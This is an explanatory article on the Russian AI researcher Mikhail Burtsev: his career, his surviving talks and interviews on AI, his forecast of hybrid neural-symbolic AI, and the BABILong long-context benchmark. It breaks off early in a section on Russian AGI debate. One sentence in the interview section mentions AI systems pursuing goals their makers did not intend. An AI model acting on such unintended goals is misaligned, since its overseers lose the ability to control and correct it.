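# Mikhail Burtsev's Russian-language interviews and talks on the prospects and risks of AGI

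## Who Mikhail Burtsev is and what record exists of his remarks

Mikhail Burtsev is a Russian machine learning researcher. He set up and ran a neural networks laboratory at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), founded the open-source project DeepPavlov there, and became scientific director of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow. Since about the end of 2022 he has worked at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences. During his Moscow years he gave talks and interviews in Russian about where artificial intelligence was heading, and these bear, mostly indirectly, on the prospects and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The abbreviation AGI does not appear in any surviving text of his remarks. The nearest equivalent, "strong AI", appears once, on a co-authored slide.

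### Four terms

AGI means an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The philosopher Dubrovsky (2021), in *The Task of the Creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a system that "approaches the functional capabilities of natural intelligence", which is a looser test because a machine can come close to human abilities without covering all of them. Russian speakers also say "strong" or "general" AI, not always in the same sense. On the slide just mentioned, from *Технологии искусственного интеллекта* ("Technologies of artificial intelligence"), Demin and Burtsev ask whether "universal thinking / strong AI" is possible, treating the two as one thing, and cheerfully answer why not, let's try together.

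A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a new number to other units. During training, the network receives many examples with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the error. *Dualism in Solving the Problem of Artificial Intelligence*, Serious Science's English text of a lecture by Burtsev on joining neural networks with logic, introduces the units as a loose imitation of nerve cells.

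A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. All it does is predict the next token (a word or part of one), as Gubanov (2026) explains in *Большие языковые модели* ("Large language models"). It continues a prompt one token at a time, and because it works with probabilities, the same prompt can lead to several different continuations. With enough scale, it can handle a wide range of tasks. Gubanov dates the surge in the popularity of large language models to 2022, and almost all of Burtsev's known remarks in Russian about AI date from that year or earlier.

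A dialogue system is a program that holds a conversation with a person, such as a chatbot or a voice assistant. Some only chat, while others work towards a goal and ask the user for any information they still need. A dialogue system may contain a language model, but it can also have many other parts. Burtsev presented one such design, DeepPavlov Agent, in a 2020 talk in English. According to the abstract in GitNation's *Mikhail Burtsev*, it runs separate conversational "skills" side by side, and they share a memory of the dialogue's current state.

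### Career

Burtsev studied microelectronics at the Moscow Power Engineering Institute and then earned a doctorate in computer science at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics, according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' profile *Mikhail Burtsev*. The profile gives no dates, but the Russian mathematical database Math-Net.Ru lists dated publications in its entry *Burtsev, Mikhail Sergeevich*. They include a 2000 Keldysh preprint, written with two co-authors, on how purposeful behaviour can emerge through evolution, a 2002 sequel on hierarchies of goals, and a 2007 simulation of ageing in "artificial life", the study of simple computer creatures that reproduce and compete. The entry gives his degree as candidate of physical and mathematical sciences, the Russian counterpart of a PhD.

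He then moved into brain research. He held senior research posts at the Anokhin Institute of Normal Physiology and later at the Kurchatov Institute, a national research centre in Moscow, and visiting posts at Cambridge. The title slide of Demin and Burtsev lists him as head of Kurchatov's neuroscience department. The same slides describe "neuroanimats", robots controlled by a network of living nerve cells, and Math-Net.Ru lists papers of his on cultures of living neurons from 2012 to 2015, so he was probably at Kurchatov around those years. His work there explains why one website later introduced this computer scientist as a neurophysiologist.

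The work that made Burtsev known began in 2015, when he joined a "Foresight Fleet", a discussion held on a ship on the Volga, as he recalled in *Where the world of neural networks is heading*, an interview about deep learning and conversational AI. The Agency for Strategic Initiatives ran the discussion as part of the National Technology Initiative (NTI), a Russian state programme to create companies that could lead new world markets. Personal assistants were one of the topics, and the discussion led to iPavlov, an MIPT project on conversational AI. By November 2016 he was lecturing at MIPT on neural networks and their achievements, in *Мозграфы* (2016), whose title plays on the Russian words for "brain" and "graph".

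According to a biography from MIL Team, a machine-learning group, Burtsev led iPavlov in 2017–2019. The surviving copy is missing the name at the top, but the positions it lists fit nobody else. His laboratory released the first version of the DeepPavlov software library in early 2018, and he has said that about half of its installations came from the United States. In 2019–2020 he was scientific leader of the laboratory's team in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for university-built chatbots. DeepPavlov's undated *Who We Are* lists him as head of the whole project.

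The NTI and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, backed iPavlov. Sputnik's *Russian University Launches Supercomputer for ‘Conversational’ Intelligence* (2017) describes the project as joint work with Sberbank within the NTI, at a time when Russia was trying to depend less on foreign technology. RUDN University's *“iPavlov” LLC*, a short profile of the company that MIPT later spun off from the project, mentions Sberbank's "industrial support". According to ICT.Moscow's *iPavlov*, a project description on a portal supported by the Moscow government, the bank also provided documents and records of dialogues between people for training. The description adds that such a system could one day replace call-centre staff and consultants. None of these accounts gives a sum or shows how the backers divided the cost.

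When Burtsev talked about machines that understand people, he was also describing what his laboratory was building with Sberbank, which had an obvious use for it. This is relevant to interpreting his remarks but should not be overstated, because his interest in purposeful behaviour in machines is some seventeen years older than the project, and the laboratory had other partners. By the time of the interview it had projects with Huawei, and DeepPavlov reports a $250,000 research grant that came with selection for the 2020–2021 Alexa Prize. The group had also run international chatbot competitions with Carnegie Mellon, McGill and Facebook.

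The London Institute's profile of Burtsev confirms that he was scientific director of AIRI but gives no dates. He probably took the post between autumn 2020 and the end of 2022, because the interview, which internal clues date to autumn 2020, introduces him only as head of the MIPT laboratory, and he was in London by the end of 2022. AIRI gives its mission as the creation of "universal artificial intelligence systems that solve real-world problems", and its home page names no funder. Dubrovsky credits Sberbank with the leading role in organising a Russian research programme on AGI in these years, which makes the bank a plausible backer of AIRI but does not establish that it funded the institute.

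Burtsev moved to London after the war in Ukraine began. In *The language of maths*, a Times feature dated 22 May and evidently from 2023, Whipple reported that Burtsev had been there for six months. "When everything happened I understood I could not do global science," Burtsev told him, adding that he "did not want to participate". Burtsev holds a Landau Fellowship, one of five posts the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences created for theorists from Russia. There he researches continual learning (adding new knowledge without losing the old), neural networks with added memory, and AI-assisted mathematics. He also has an appointment at the London School of Economics from December 2024 to November 2027, where, according to LSE, he contributes to research on how cooperation gives rise to complex organisation.

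### The record of appearances

The last two items on the list are a Russian podcast from his time at AIRI and the programme of an MIPT conference, *Designing Interdisciplinary Research in the Context of Convergence of Natural Sciences* (2023). The podcast is known through an index of its contents, *Таймкоды и материалы к подкасту “Тренды в AI, NLP и проект DeepPavlop”* ("Time codes and materials for the podcast 'Trends in AI, NLP and the DeepPavlov project'", with the project's name misspelt in the original). The table also includes his few English appearances, to show the chronology of the whole record.

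| Date | Outlet or occasion | Form | Language | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, 2014 or later | 27th annual conference of the Nuclear Society of Russia | Joint presentation with Vyacheslav Demin | Russian | Slides |
| Undated, 2016 or later | Serious Science | Lecture on logic and neural networks | English; Russian original not found | Edited text |
| 25 November 2016 | MIPT mathematical workshop | Lecture on neural networks | Russian title | Title, time and place |
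| September 2017 | Vesti.ru | Comment on a new supercomputer | Russian | A few sentences in English, through Sputnik |
| 13 November 2017 | Occasion not given | Talk on iPavlov | Russian title | Title, in Math-Net.Ru |
| 4 October 2019 | MIPT mathematical workshop | Lecture on deep neural networks and the revival of AI | Russian title | Title, in Math-Net.Ru |
| 2020 | ML conf EU | 27-minute talk on DeepPavlov Agent | English | Abstract, in GitNation |
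| Undated, probably autumn 2020 | Probably Habr, a Russian technology site | Interview | Russian original not found | Machine translation into English, with gaps |
| Undated, AIRI period | Podcast on YouTube | Conversation of more than 100 minutes | Russian | Time codes with links to the recording |
| 22 May, evidently 2023 | The Times | Feature article | English | Full text; on war and emigration, not AI |
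| 2 October 2023 | MIPT conference | Talk on the powers and limits of large language models | Title in Russian and English | Programme entry |

The contents of some undated items help date them. The slides include a 2014 figure for a brain-inspired IBM chip, so they date from 2014 or later. In the lecture, a neural network's victory over a human at Go is described as a recent triumph, which suggests 2016 or soon after. The interview ends with an advertisement for an online hackathon on 10 October and mentions an Amazon competition about to start in November. The known dates of the Alexa Prize place the interview in 2020.

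Searches of Habr, PostNauka (a Russian popular-science site), Forbes Russia, RBC and Russian news found no Russian-language interview or article by Burtsev from after his move to London. The only record found from that period is the MIPT programme of October 2023, which lists him under his London affiliation. The organisers expected him to speak, and the conference allowed speakers to take part online, but nothing confirms that he gave the talk, or in which language. This gap matters because the talk's announced subject is the one on which his later views would be most useful.

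More remarks may exist in sources that remain unchecked, including the news site N+1, the agency TASS, MIPT's magazine and the recordings of AI Journey, a conference associated with Sberbank. The Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant also remains unchecked. It has covered the London fellowships, according to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Arnold & Landau Junior Fellowships* (2024), and may have spoken to the fellows. Whipple found Burtsev "understandably more reticent" than his Ukrainian colleague about the war, but whether that caution extends to his public speaking in general is unknown.

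### How far to trust the wording

The podcast is by far the best source for his exact words because it records him speaking in Russian. Somebody else wrote the time codes as headings for listeners, so the entry "Думают ли языковые модели?" ("Do language models think?") at 1:16:58 shows that the question came up, but not how he answered it.

The interview is richer, but its text is in worse condition. It survives as an automatic translation on a mirror site, and in places the original Russian letters have dropped out, leaving strings of punctuation. His answer on the future of programming tools is missing its opening and parts of a list, though its closing paragraph is intact. Most of a passage about his group's hackathons is also missing. Where whole paragraphs survive, they are coherent, and a reader can rely on them for the gist. Quoting them as his words is riskier because a journalist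 edited the conversation before it was machine-translated. The piece was also promotional, closing with an appeal from Leader-ID, an events platform, for people to join a programme supporting AI projects, which may account for some of the enthusiasm.

The text of the lecture names no speaker and lists an editor, Marika Kutidze, as its author. The attribution to Burtsev rests on a separate Serious Science page that lists the same title and describes him as the person discussing the subject, which is enough to accept the lecture as his. The English wording is less reliable. It places the birth of AI research in the "late 20th century", decades after the field began in the 1950s, and it describes IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as calculating to "a shallow depth" in a sentence about its superiority over people. These look like slips in translation or editing. The overall argument is clear enough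 to report, but no conclusion should depend on the wording of a single phrase.

Demin and Burtsev's slides are in the original Russian, but we can't tell which of the two wrote the line about strong AI. The 2017 comment reached English readers through a reposted copy of a Sputnik version of the Vesti.ru original, with a cut in the middle, and in any case it is about the value of fast hardware. Four talks survive only as titles, which show what subjects he chose to speak on in Russian, and when.

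## The lecture on combining logic with neural networks

Burtsev's fullest surviving account of how AI might advance is a short popular lecture, which Serious Science published in English as *Dualism in Solving the Problem of Artificial Intelligence*. The "dualism" is a split between research on artificial neural networks and research on symbolic AI, in which a machine applies facts and rules of inference that people write down. Burtsev expected the future to lie in hybrid AI, which combines the two.

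### Whose lecture it is, and when he gave it

Serious Science's theme page *neural network* names Burtsev as the lecture's speaker. The article page carries an editor's name, but this is no reason to doubt that the lecture is Burtsev's, because the site evidently puts its editor's name on other people's talks. On the theme page, the same name appears beside *The Military History of Ideas*, which the Serious Science index credits to the sociologist Viktor Vakhshtayn. A second copy of the lecture's text has no byline.

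A Russian original probably exists, most likely on PostNauka. According to Serious Science's *FAQ*, Ivar Maksutov founded both sites. The index also gives the lecture and two of Vakhshtayn's pieces consecutive item numbers, so somebody may have uploaded existing texts as a batch. But no Russian version has turned up, and the link to PostNauka remains a guess.

The best estimate of the lecture's date, based on its content, is 2016 or 2017. The "recent" victory at the board game Go is probably AlphaGo's defeat of the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo is a program from the London company DeepMind. Burtsev mentions neither language models nor chatbots, although he was running iPavlov from 2017.

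### Building from below and analysing from above

The lecture begins with two ways to reproduce human intelligence. Since intelligence depends on the brain, researchers can model individual nerve cells and assemble them into something that solves intellectual tasks. Or they can study how people solve problems, break the process into parts and look for algorithms that produce the same results. Biology is irrelevant to the second approach, and Burtsev remarks that nobody is trying to grow a copy of a human in order to make a robot.

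His own work at the Kurchatov Institute belonged to the brain-modelling tradition. His slides with Vyacheslav Demin give an early account of why anyone should build AI. Demin and Burtsev start with "anthropomorphic" or ill-posed problems, such as recognising patterns, understanding speech, forecasting and making decisions. A problem is ill-posed when the data do not determine a single stable answer, as when a blurred photograph could show any of several faces. They also want machines that generalise from what they learn, adapt to changing conditions, restore noisy data and keep working after minor damage. Brains do all of this, but these abilities are hard to produce with a list of rules. They give no social or economic goal on that slide, although they later list commercial uses, from voice assistants to reading X-rays.

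The neuroanimats were an almost literal case of building from below. A robot's sensors sent data to a culture of neurons, and the culture's activity steered the robot. The approach was attractive because researchers could record and stimulate the whole of this small "brain" at the level of single cells, which existing methods did not allow in an animal. Demin and Burtsev admit that it had a big drawback, since nobody had a reliable way to teach the culture anything. They hoped that understanding how cells learn would lead to new algorithms for AI.

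Two other slides show how much was still missing. On one, about text processing, the pair list tasks such as judging the tone of a passage or guessing whether a man or a woman wrote it, and then add "Semantics?" On the slide about strong AI, they break the brain into nine functions, including attention, memory, forming associations and choosing actions. Neither language nor logical inference has its own entry, whereas Burtsev gives logic a much larger part in the lecture.

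### What an ontology does, and where it fails

Most early researchers found the symbolic approach more promising, and for decades it developed faster while work on neural networks continued on the margins of the field. The main product of the symbolic approach was the knowledge-based system, also called an expert system. Such a system needs the facts of the case at hand and an ontology, which is a formal description of the concepts in a subject area, how they relate and the rules for reasoning about them. A program applies the rules to the facts to derive new facts, check a statement or make a prediction.

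Here is a medical example that is not from the lecture. Suppose a chest clinic has an ontology in which a solid nodule is a kind of lung nodule, every nodule has a width, and a PET scan (which shows how active a tissue is) is one of the tests for nodules. A simplified rule might be to consider a PET scan if a patient has a solid lung nodule wider than 8 millimetres. When somebody enters that a patient has a solid nodule 11 millimetres wide, the program matches this fact to the rule and recommends the scan. A doctor who disagrees can see which rule produced the recommendation.

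Chess suits this style of AI well because a few rules define every legal move and the goal is exact. Burtsev's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by combining the formal rules of the game with the calculation of possible continuations. Few problems outside formal games are so clearly defined. To build a knowledge-based system, a team needs an expert in the field and someone who can translate the expert's knowledge into formal statements. Together they have to foresee as many real cases as possible. In the imaginary clinic, they would need rules for a nodule that has grown since last year, a patient who cannot have a PET scan, and a shadow that nobody can identify.

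Burtsev concludes that ontologies worked excellently in narrow areas and failed in broad ones. He adds that these systems could not improve themselves, take in new information or deal with tasks that people had not managed to formalise. The point about new information is too strong, at least in the English wording. A knowledge-based system can easily take in a new fact that fits a concept it already has, but a person has to write any new concepts and rules.

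### Learning from examples, and the Go program

A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to spell out the knowledge for it. Burtsev remarks in passing that the network may build its own ontology as it learns, in a way that people cannot predict. That remark has held up better than much of the rest of the lecture.

A neural network that starts from nothing needs a great many examples, whereas experts can put most of what a formal system needs into it by hand, leaving only small adjustments. For a long time researchers had neither the examples nor the computers to process them. Burtsev describes a stagnation in the early 2000s, when scientists treated "artificial intelligence" as almost a term of abuse and associated it with charlatans who made unrealistic predictions. About ten years later, large collections of data had built up, and more powerful computers made much larger networks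 possible, with many layers of units. Image recognition changed first. By his account, networks went within a few years from making several times as many mistakes as people to classifying objects better than people.

Go matters to his argument because AlphaGo was already a hybrid of neural networks and search. A program that plays by calculation alone has to consider each possible move, every reply to it, every reply to those, and so on. With roughly 250 legal moves in a typical Go position, looking six moves ahead means examining about 250⁶ sequences, or some 240 trillion. AlphaGo's designers trained neural networks on a large number of games so that the program could judge which moves looked promising and whether a position was good or bad. The search still had to work out what followed from each move, but it followed only the promising ones. If it kept ten at each step, the same six-move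 search would cover 10⁶ sequences, or one million. (Ten is an illustrative figure; the real search was more flexible.) Burtsev compares the networks' contribution to a player's intuition.

### The proposal

Burtsev then turns to the future of AI in general. In some fields examples are hard to find, which limits what a network can learn. People have already written vast ontologies, and it would be a waste not to use them. The networks of the time were excellent at classification but did not match logic-based systems in planning and long calculations. He therefore suggests using networks to recognise the situation and connect it to the right entries in an ontology, and an ontology-based component to reason about it and plan what to do.

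In the clinic, a network would detect a solid nodule 11 millimetres wide in the scan, with a probability of 0.93. The ontology would classify the finding as a lung nodule and supply the tests that apply, and the rule would select a PET scan. The rule needs the network because it cannot read an image, while a network trained only to label images has no information about which test should follow.

Most of the difficulty lies in connecting the network to the rules. The network outputs a probability, but the rule needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. If it is 0.9, this patient gets the recommendation and another patient at 0.88 does not, although their scans may look almost the same. If the network mistakes a blood vessel for a nodule, the rules will select a test for a nodule that is not there, even though every logical step is valid. The system also cannot represent an unusual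 finding that has no entry in the ontology, which is an old weakness of hand-written knowledge. Burtsev does not discuss these problems. He ends by saying that the remaining task is to find a good way to combine the approaches.

AlphaGo also supports his plan less than it appears to. The program needed no ontology beyond the rules of the game, and it always had the exact position of every stone. Its success showed that learned judgement and exact search work well together in a closed world. It left open whether people could write down enough of the open world for a machine to reason about it, and by Burtsev's own account, earlier attempts had a poor record.

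Even so, he kept the idea for years. His autumn 2020 interview touches on linking the language model GPT to a logical view of the world, and the time codes of his podcast include an entry called "Hybrid AI".

Burtsev gives no date for AGI in the lecture and does not discuss danger. He presents a hybrid as the way forward for the field, but does not claim that it would match people across the full range of intellectual tasks. The Kurchatov slides contain nothing on risk either. Demin and Burtsev list military target recognition and automatic share trading among the existing uses of AI without commenting on what could go wrong, though they may have said more aloud.

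### How the forecast has held up

Language models, the biggest advance since the lecture, learn a great deal about concepts and their relations by learning to predict text, without experts having to build an ontology by hand. This is much closer to Burtsev's passing remark about networks that build their own ontologies than to his main forecast.

Two of his reasons for expecting a hybrid are also much weaker now. A model trained on an enormous amount of general text can often do a new task from instructions or a few examples, so a shortage of examples in one field is less of an obstacle than it was. Logic-based systems are also no longer the only ones that can plan, since language models now plan and carry out long programming tasks.

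Results in mathematics support Burtsev better. In 2024 AlphaProof, a system from the makers of AlphaGo, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 also pair a neural model with a formal checker. Lean is symbolic in Burtsev's sense, with exact definitions and fixed rules of inference. A language model can write a convincing but flawed argument, but the checker rejects any step that does not follow from the rules, so people can trust the proof without trusting the model.

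Burtsev, however, wanted networks to recognise situations and logic to do the reasoning and planning, whereas in AlphaProof the network does much of the reasoning and logic verifies the result. AlphaGo is a closer precedent, because its network also made proposals that an exact procedure tested. Mathematics is also especially well suited to formal methods, since every concept in it can be defined precisely, so success in mathematics is little evidence that ontologies can work in medicine or everyday life.

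Burtsev's forecast has come true in a loose sense, since neural networks do gain a lot from being combined with exact symbolic systems, at least where exactness is possible. But he specifically expected ontologies to do the planning, and general-purpose AI has developed differently. Some researchers still work on something close to his version. Golovko, Golenkov and colleagues, for example, contributed a paper on integrating large language models with knowledge bases to *Proceedings OSTIS 2025* (2025), a conference volume from Minsk.

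## The interview and podcast on dialogue, understanding, work and ethics

By autumn 2020, Burtsev had a new candidate for the neural half of his hybrid: GPT, OpenAI's family of language models trained on an enormous amount of text. In the interview *Where the world of neural networks is heading*, he proposed linking GPT to formal knowledge, explained what he thought it lacked, and guessed how long it would take to add what was missing. That guess is the closest thing to a timeline in his surviving Russian remarks, but it is about assistants that understand people, and he gives no date for AGI.

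### Where deep learning still had room

The interviewer asked whether deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, was nearing its limits. Burtsev thought it depended on the field. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, had gone from Atari video games to AlphaGo and then, in his view, begun to stall. He saw no ceiling yet in language, where researchers had moved from older designs to the transformer, a network in which each word can draw directly on other words in the text. GPT is a transformer, and Burtsev called its progress purely "extensive", meaning it came from adding more resources rather than new ideas. He thought there was still room for this kind of progress, though he added that it was almost impossible to predict anything.

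He was right about language, where larger models kept improving for years. Reinforcement learning began advancing again partly because researchers started using it to train language models.

Burtsev was less sure why large networks work so well. The rule in classical statistics is to avoid a model with about as many adjustable numbers as examples, because it can memorise the examples, including their errors, and then fail on new ones. Large networks break this rule and still do well on new data. His intuition came from a result by Ivan Skorokhodov, a member of his laboratory. Every setting of a network's weights gives some amount of error on a task. Skorokhodov showed that one can choose a flat slice through the space of all settings so that the errors, plotted point by point, form almost any picture. Burtsev took this as a sign that a network can learn its task even under absurd restrictions,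 though he offered it only as a simplified intuition. The result shows how flexible these networks are, which was the classical concern, but it doesn't explain why they do well on examples they have never seen.

### What GPT lacked

When the interviewer asked where to expect the next leap, Burtsev laughed and said he could answer that it would come from uniting all his favourite subjects. He then said that a problem with GPT models is that they "have no purpose in life" (quoted from a machine translation). They produce human-like text, he said, but cannot tie it to a situation or to anybody's goals.

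His first remedy was to connect GPT to Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as a graph of linked entries, and his second was to build in an understanding of human goals. An invented example shows what each remedy would add and how a single request passes through several skills in a system like his laboratory's DeepPavlov Agent.

Suppose someone tells an assistant that they watched *Solaris* last night and asks what else the director made. The assistant first labels the message as a question and "Solaris" as either Stanisław Lem's novel or one of its film adaptations. It then sends the message to several skills at once. A film skill answers that Andrei Tarkovsky also made *Stalker*, a book skill comments on Lem, and a small-talk skill asks whether the person enjoyed the film. Another component compares these replies and picks the film skill's, since the question was about a director.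 The shared memory records the topic, so if the person next asks "How long is it?", the assistant can tell that "it" means *Stalker*.

Wikidata would make the film skill more reliable. The entry for Tarkovsky's *Solaris* has a link labelled "director" that leads to Tarkovsky, and similar links lead from him to his other films. GPT on its own would produce a plausible title, which is usually fine for a famous director but riskier for an obscure one.

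A correct title may still be useless, since *Stalker* runs for more than two and a half hours and the person may have wanted something short to watch with a tired parent. Burtsev therefore wanted to train another model to steer the text generator and help people achieve their goals. It would need to understand the person's words, goal and situation, and then plan what to do. He thought reinforcement learning was best for the planning. In the example, the assistant might learn from experience to ask how much time the person has before recommending anything.

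He also mentioned searching automatically for better network designs, for instance with evolutionary methods, an approach related to his earliest research. He did not expect quick results because there are too many possible designs to search. He said that how to combine all these parts was an open question.

### Why conversation came first

At the time of the Volga discussion, Alexa, Siri and Yandex's Alice were already in use, and Burtsev saw poor understanding between people and computers as the obvious barrier. Meanwhile, neural networks were getting better at many hard tasks. The iPavlov project aimed to build an open software library for dialogue, research language, and solve particular business problems.

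By 2020 he was arguing more broadly that once an assistant could understand a person's goals, people could use it to start on other tasks, such as analysing images, medical records or the state of the economy, or choosing what to buy. This is a reason to see conversation as a step towards general AI, although he does not use the term. A good assistant needs language, knowledge of the world and planning, and it gives people a single way to reach many specialised programs. But an assistant that passes requests to good specialised programs can still fail at any task for which nobody has built one.

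Burtsev's laboratory won a place in the Alexa Prize against some 350 applicants. The aim was a chatbot that people would enjoy talking to for 20 minutes. The laboratory's system held about 100,000 conversations with users in the United States and earned an average rating of roughly 3.35 to 3.4 out of 5. Burtsev considered this quite good, but he still called the gap between machines and people in live conversation significant, though shrinking every year. He was also wary of easy successes, such as a GPT model that had recently been given a Twitter account and gained many followers who did not know that a program was writing the posts. He pointed out that short, general and "profound" statements suit such a model well.

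Burtsev hoped that hardware would improve quickly enough for researchers to combine language models, knowledge graphs and reinforcement learning within five to ten years, between 2025 and 2030. This would bring a "quantum leap" in how well machines understand people. Much of this has happened on schedule, since developers now routinely train language models with reinforcement learning. Knowledge graphs, like ontologies, have played a smaller part than he expected, partly because models can search the web for facts they have not learned.

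He treats the lack of purpose only as a shortcoming. Much of the worry about loss of control concerns systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and adding a planner to a language model makes it more relevant. The interview does not cover what should happen when an assistant misreads a person's goal or when the goal is harmful, and the interviewer did not ask about danger.

Burtsev commented on employment only in his own field, predicting a huge shortage of staff and urging readers to join. He did not ask whether AI would replace workers.

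### What the podcast covered

The podcast from his time at AIRI covered several of these missing subjects. His answers remain unknown, but the headings in *Таймкоды и материалы к подкасту “Тренды в AI, NLP и проект DeepPavlop* show how long the conversation spent on each. The lengths below are measured from one heading to the next.

| Starts at | Heading, translated | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 27:12 | How AI will change human employment in the coming years | 3 min 35 s |
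| 30:47 | Hybrid AI | 1 min 48 s |
| 39:03 | Natural language processing: development trends | 10 min 1 s |
| 1:05:03 | What dialogue systems lack | 11 min 55 s |
| 1:16:58 | Do language models think? | 2 min 18 s |
| 1:19:16 | Ethical problems of large models | 13 min 47 s |
| 1:33:03 | AI research in Russia | 8 min 37 s |

Ethics got more time than any other subject on the list, and six times as much as whether language models think. So Burtsev did discuss the problems of large models at some length in Russian, though not in the interview. But the "ethical problems" in the heading could mean insulting or biased output, personal data in the training text, the spread of false information, or systems that people cannot control. The best place to start looking for his views on risk is 1:19:16 in the recording.

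The list of materials for listeners also includes Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, a 1964 book of speculation about future technology, including thinking machines. It is unknown whether Burtsev or the host brought it up.

Two other sources contain even less. DeepPavlov's *Talk at Global AI Student Conference* announces a half-hour round table with Burtsev on the successes of AI and its near future, on Saturday 12 December, which fits 2020. No record of what he said survives. Much later, an account called "mbur", apparently his, submitted a paper titled "Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement" to Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, according to *RMT*, a research team's page there. Self-improving AI is central to debates about AGI, but the title alone doesn't show what position the paper takes, and users can submit papers they did not write.

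### BABILong, a test of what models lack

Burtsev's research measures some of what language models lack. After moving to London, he worked with colleagues at AIRI and MIPT on BABILong, which tests whether a model can reason about facts scattered through a very long text. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to its two lead authors and Burtsev, who also led the editing of the final paper.

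BABILong builds on bAbI, an older set of 20 simple tasks about characters who move around and handle objects. To answer a question such as "Where is the milk?", a model might need to combine two sentences, "Mary got the milk there" and "Mary travelled to the hallway". BABILong places such sentences far apart among passages from real books. The model has to find them, ignore similar but irrelevant sentences, and put the events in order. Because a program generates the facts, models cannot have memorised the answers during training, and the researchers can make the text as long as they like. They published versions of up to 10 million tokens.

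A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Kuratov and colleagues counted a model as successful at a given length if it answered at least 85% of the questions correctly, and as a complete failure if it scored below 30%. When a question required only one fact, most models succeeded only up to about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 succeeded up to 16,000, an eighth of its 128,000-token window, and the best models, Qwen-2.5-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, up to 64,000. With two facts, every model fell below 85% as soon as the researchers added book text. With three, the best scores were below 80%.

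The researchers concluded that popular models effectively used only 10–20% of their context. The Russian news site www1.ru, relying on AIRI's press service, gave the figure as about 20%. The figure means that the models' answers became unreliable well before the window was full, not that the models skipped four fifths of the words. It also depends on the 85% threshold, which the researchers say is not universal.

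One result bears on Burtsev's hope of attaching a store of facts to GPT. Kuratov and colleagues tried retrieval, in which a separate program searches the text for relevant passages and gives only those to the model. Accuracy was about 60% on questions that needed one fact, but fell below random guessing on questions that needed two or three. A search for "milk" finds the sentence in which Mary picks it up, but easily misses the one in which she walks to the hallway. The team had not tuned its search program, so better retrieval might improve these results. Even so, a store containing the right facts is not enough if the system cannot tell which ones belong together.

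Much smaller models did very well after training on the tasks. One was the Recurrent Memory Transformer, which Burtsev had helped to invent. It reads a text in segments of 512 tokens and passes a small memory from each segment to the next. In a text of 10 million tokens, a fact near the beginning has to be passed on almost 20,000 times. The model trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens and kept high accuracy at 10 million, and a later version handled 50 million on single-fact questions. GPT-4 had no special training for the test, so the comparison favours the small models. bAbI also uses few names and objects, and Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model can quickly learn to spot them.

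Other researchers have since beaten these models on BABILong. *Titans* (2025) reports better results than GPT-4 and the Recurrent Memory Transformer, using a model that stores text by changing its own weights as it reads. *ATLAS* (2025) describes a successor that scores more than 80% at 10 million tokens, where the accuracy of Titans drops.

It is less clear whether BABILong is still hard for the best general-purpose models. An undated database entry, Stanford AIMS's *BABILong*, marks it as saturated, which normally means that top scores are too high to separate the best models. But *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes the three-fact task as unsaturated even among leading models. Both could be right if saturation is limited to the easier tasks.

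The 10–20% figure describes 2024 models, but newer models still show the same underlying weakness on harder tests. On the synthetic part of *Oolong* (2025), which requires a model to combine information from across a text, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 91 at 8,000 tokens to 62 at 128,000, and GPT-5's from 86 to 46. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among other models. Leading models did well on several basic versions of the tasks but scored far worse as the tasks got harder.

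In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a long text difficult. They measured how widely the evidence is spread as the share of the other text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. If two short passages hold the evidence and half of the remaining text lies between them, the score is 0.5. They also counted the steps that must be done in order. Finding out which of two films came first takes two steps, because the model must look up both dates before it can compare them.

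Across 6,550 questions and four models, accuracy fell sharply as the text got longer when the evidence was widely spread, but stayed fairly stable when the evidence was all in one area. Accuracy dropped about as much when the number of dependent steps doubled as when the length of the text doubled. The step counts are rough, since the two AI systems that estimated them agreed on only about two thirds of the questions. Qin and colleagues note that models such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 now accept up to a million tokens, but they did not test either model.

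## Russian debate on AGI and its risks, and where Burtsev stands in it

Nearly all of Burtsev's statements on AGI date from 2022 or earlier, while most of the Russian statements worth comparing with them come from 2026, when AI systems could already carry out long tasks on their own. The fairest comparisons are therefore with a philosopher who wrote in 2021, a colleague at MIPT who spoke soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and a mathematician who wrote in October 2023, the month of Burtsev's last announced talk at a Russian conference.

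### Do machines think or understand?

Sberbank took the lead in putting AGI on the Russian agenda, according to Dubrovsky, a philosopher at the Russian Academy of Sciences. The bank spent its own money on a research team and computing power, and set up expert councils to discuss the main problems. It also backed the AI Journey conference, where President Putin regularly speaks. In 2021 the Sberbank executive Alexander Vedyakhin and several co-authors published what Dubrovsky calls the first Russian book to survey AGI in depth. Herman Gref, the bank's head, wrote in its preface that most existing systems were narrow and still needed people to adjust and check them. He argued that to handle varied problems as people do, machines would have to build models of cause and effect and connect new information with existing knowledge.

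According to the book, AI systems of the time could not teach themselves to work in substantially new conditions, run without a human operator who set their goals, or combine abilities such as vision, language and reasoning in a single intelligence.

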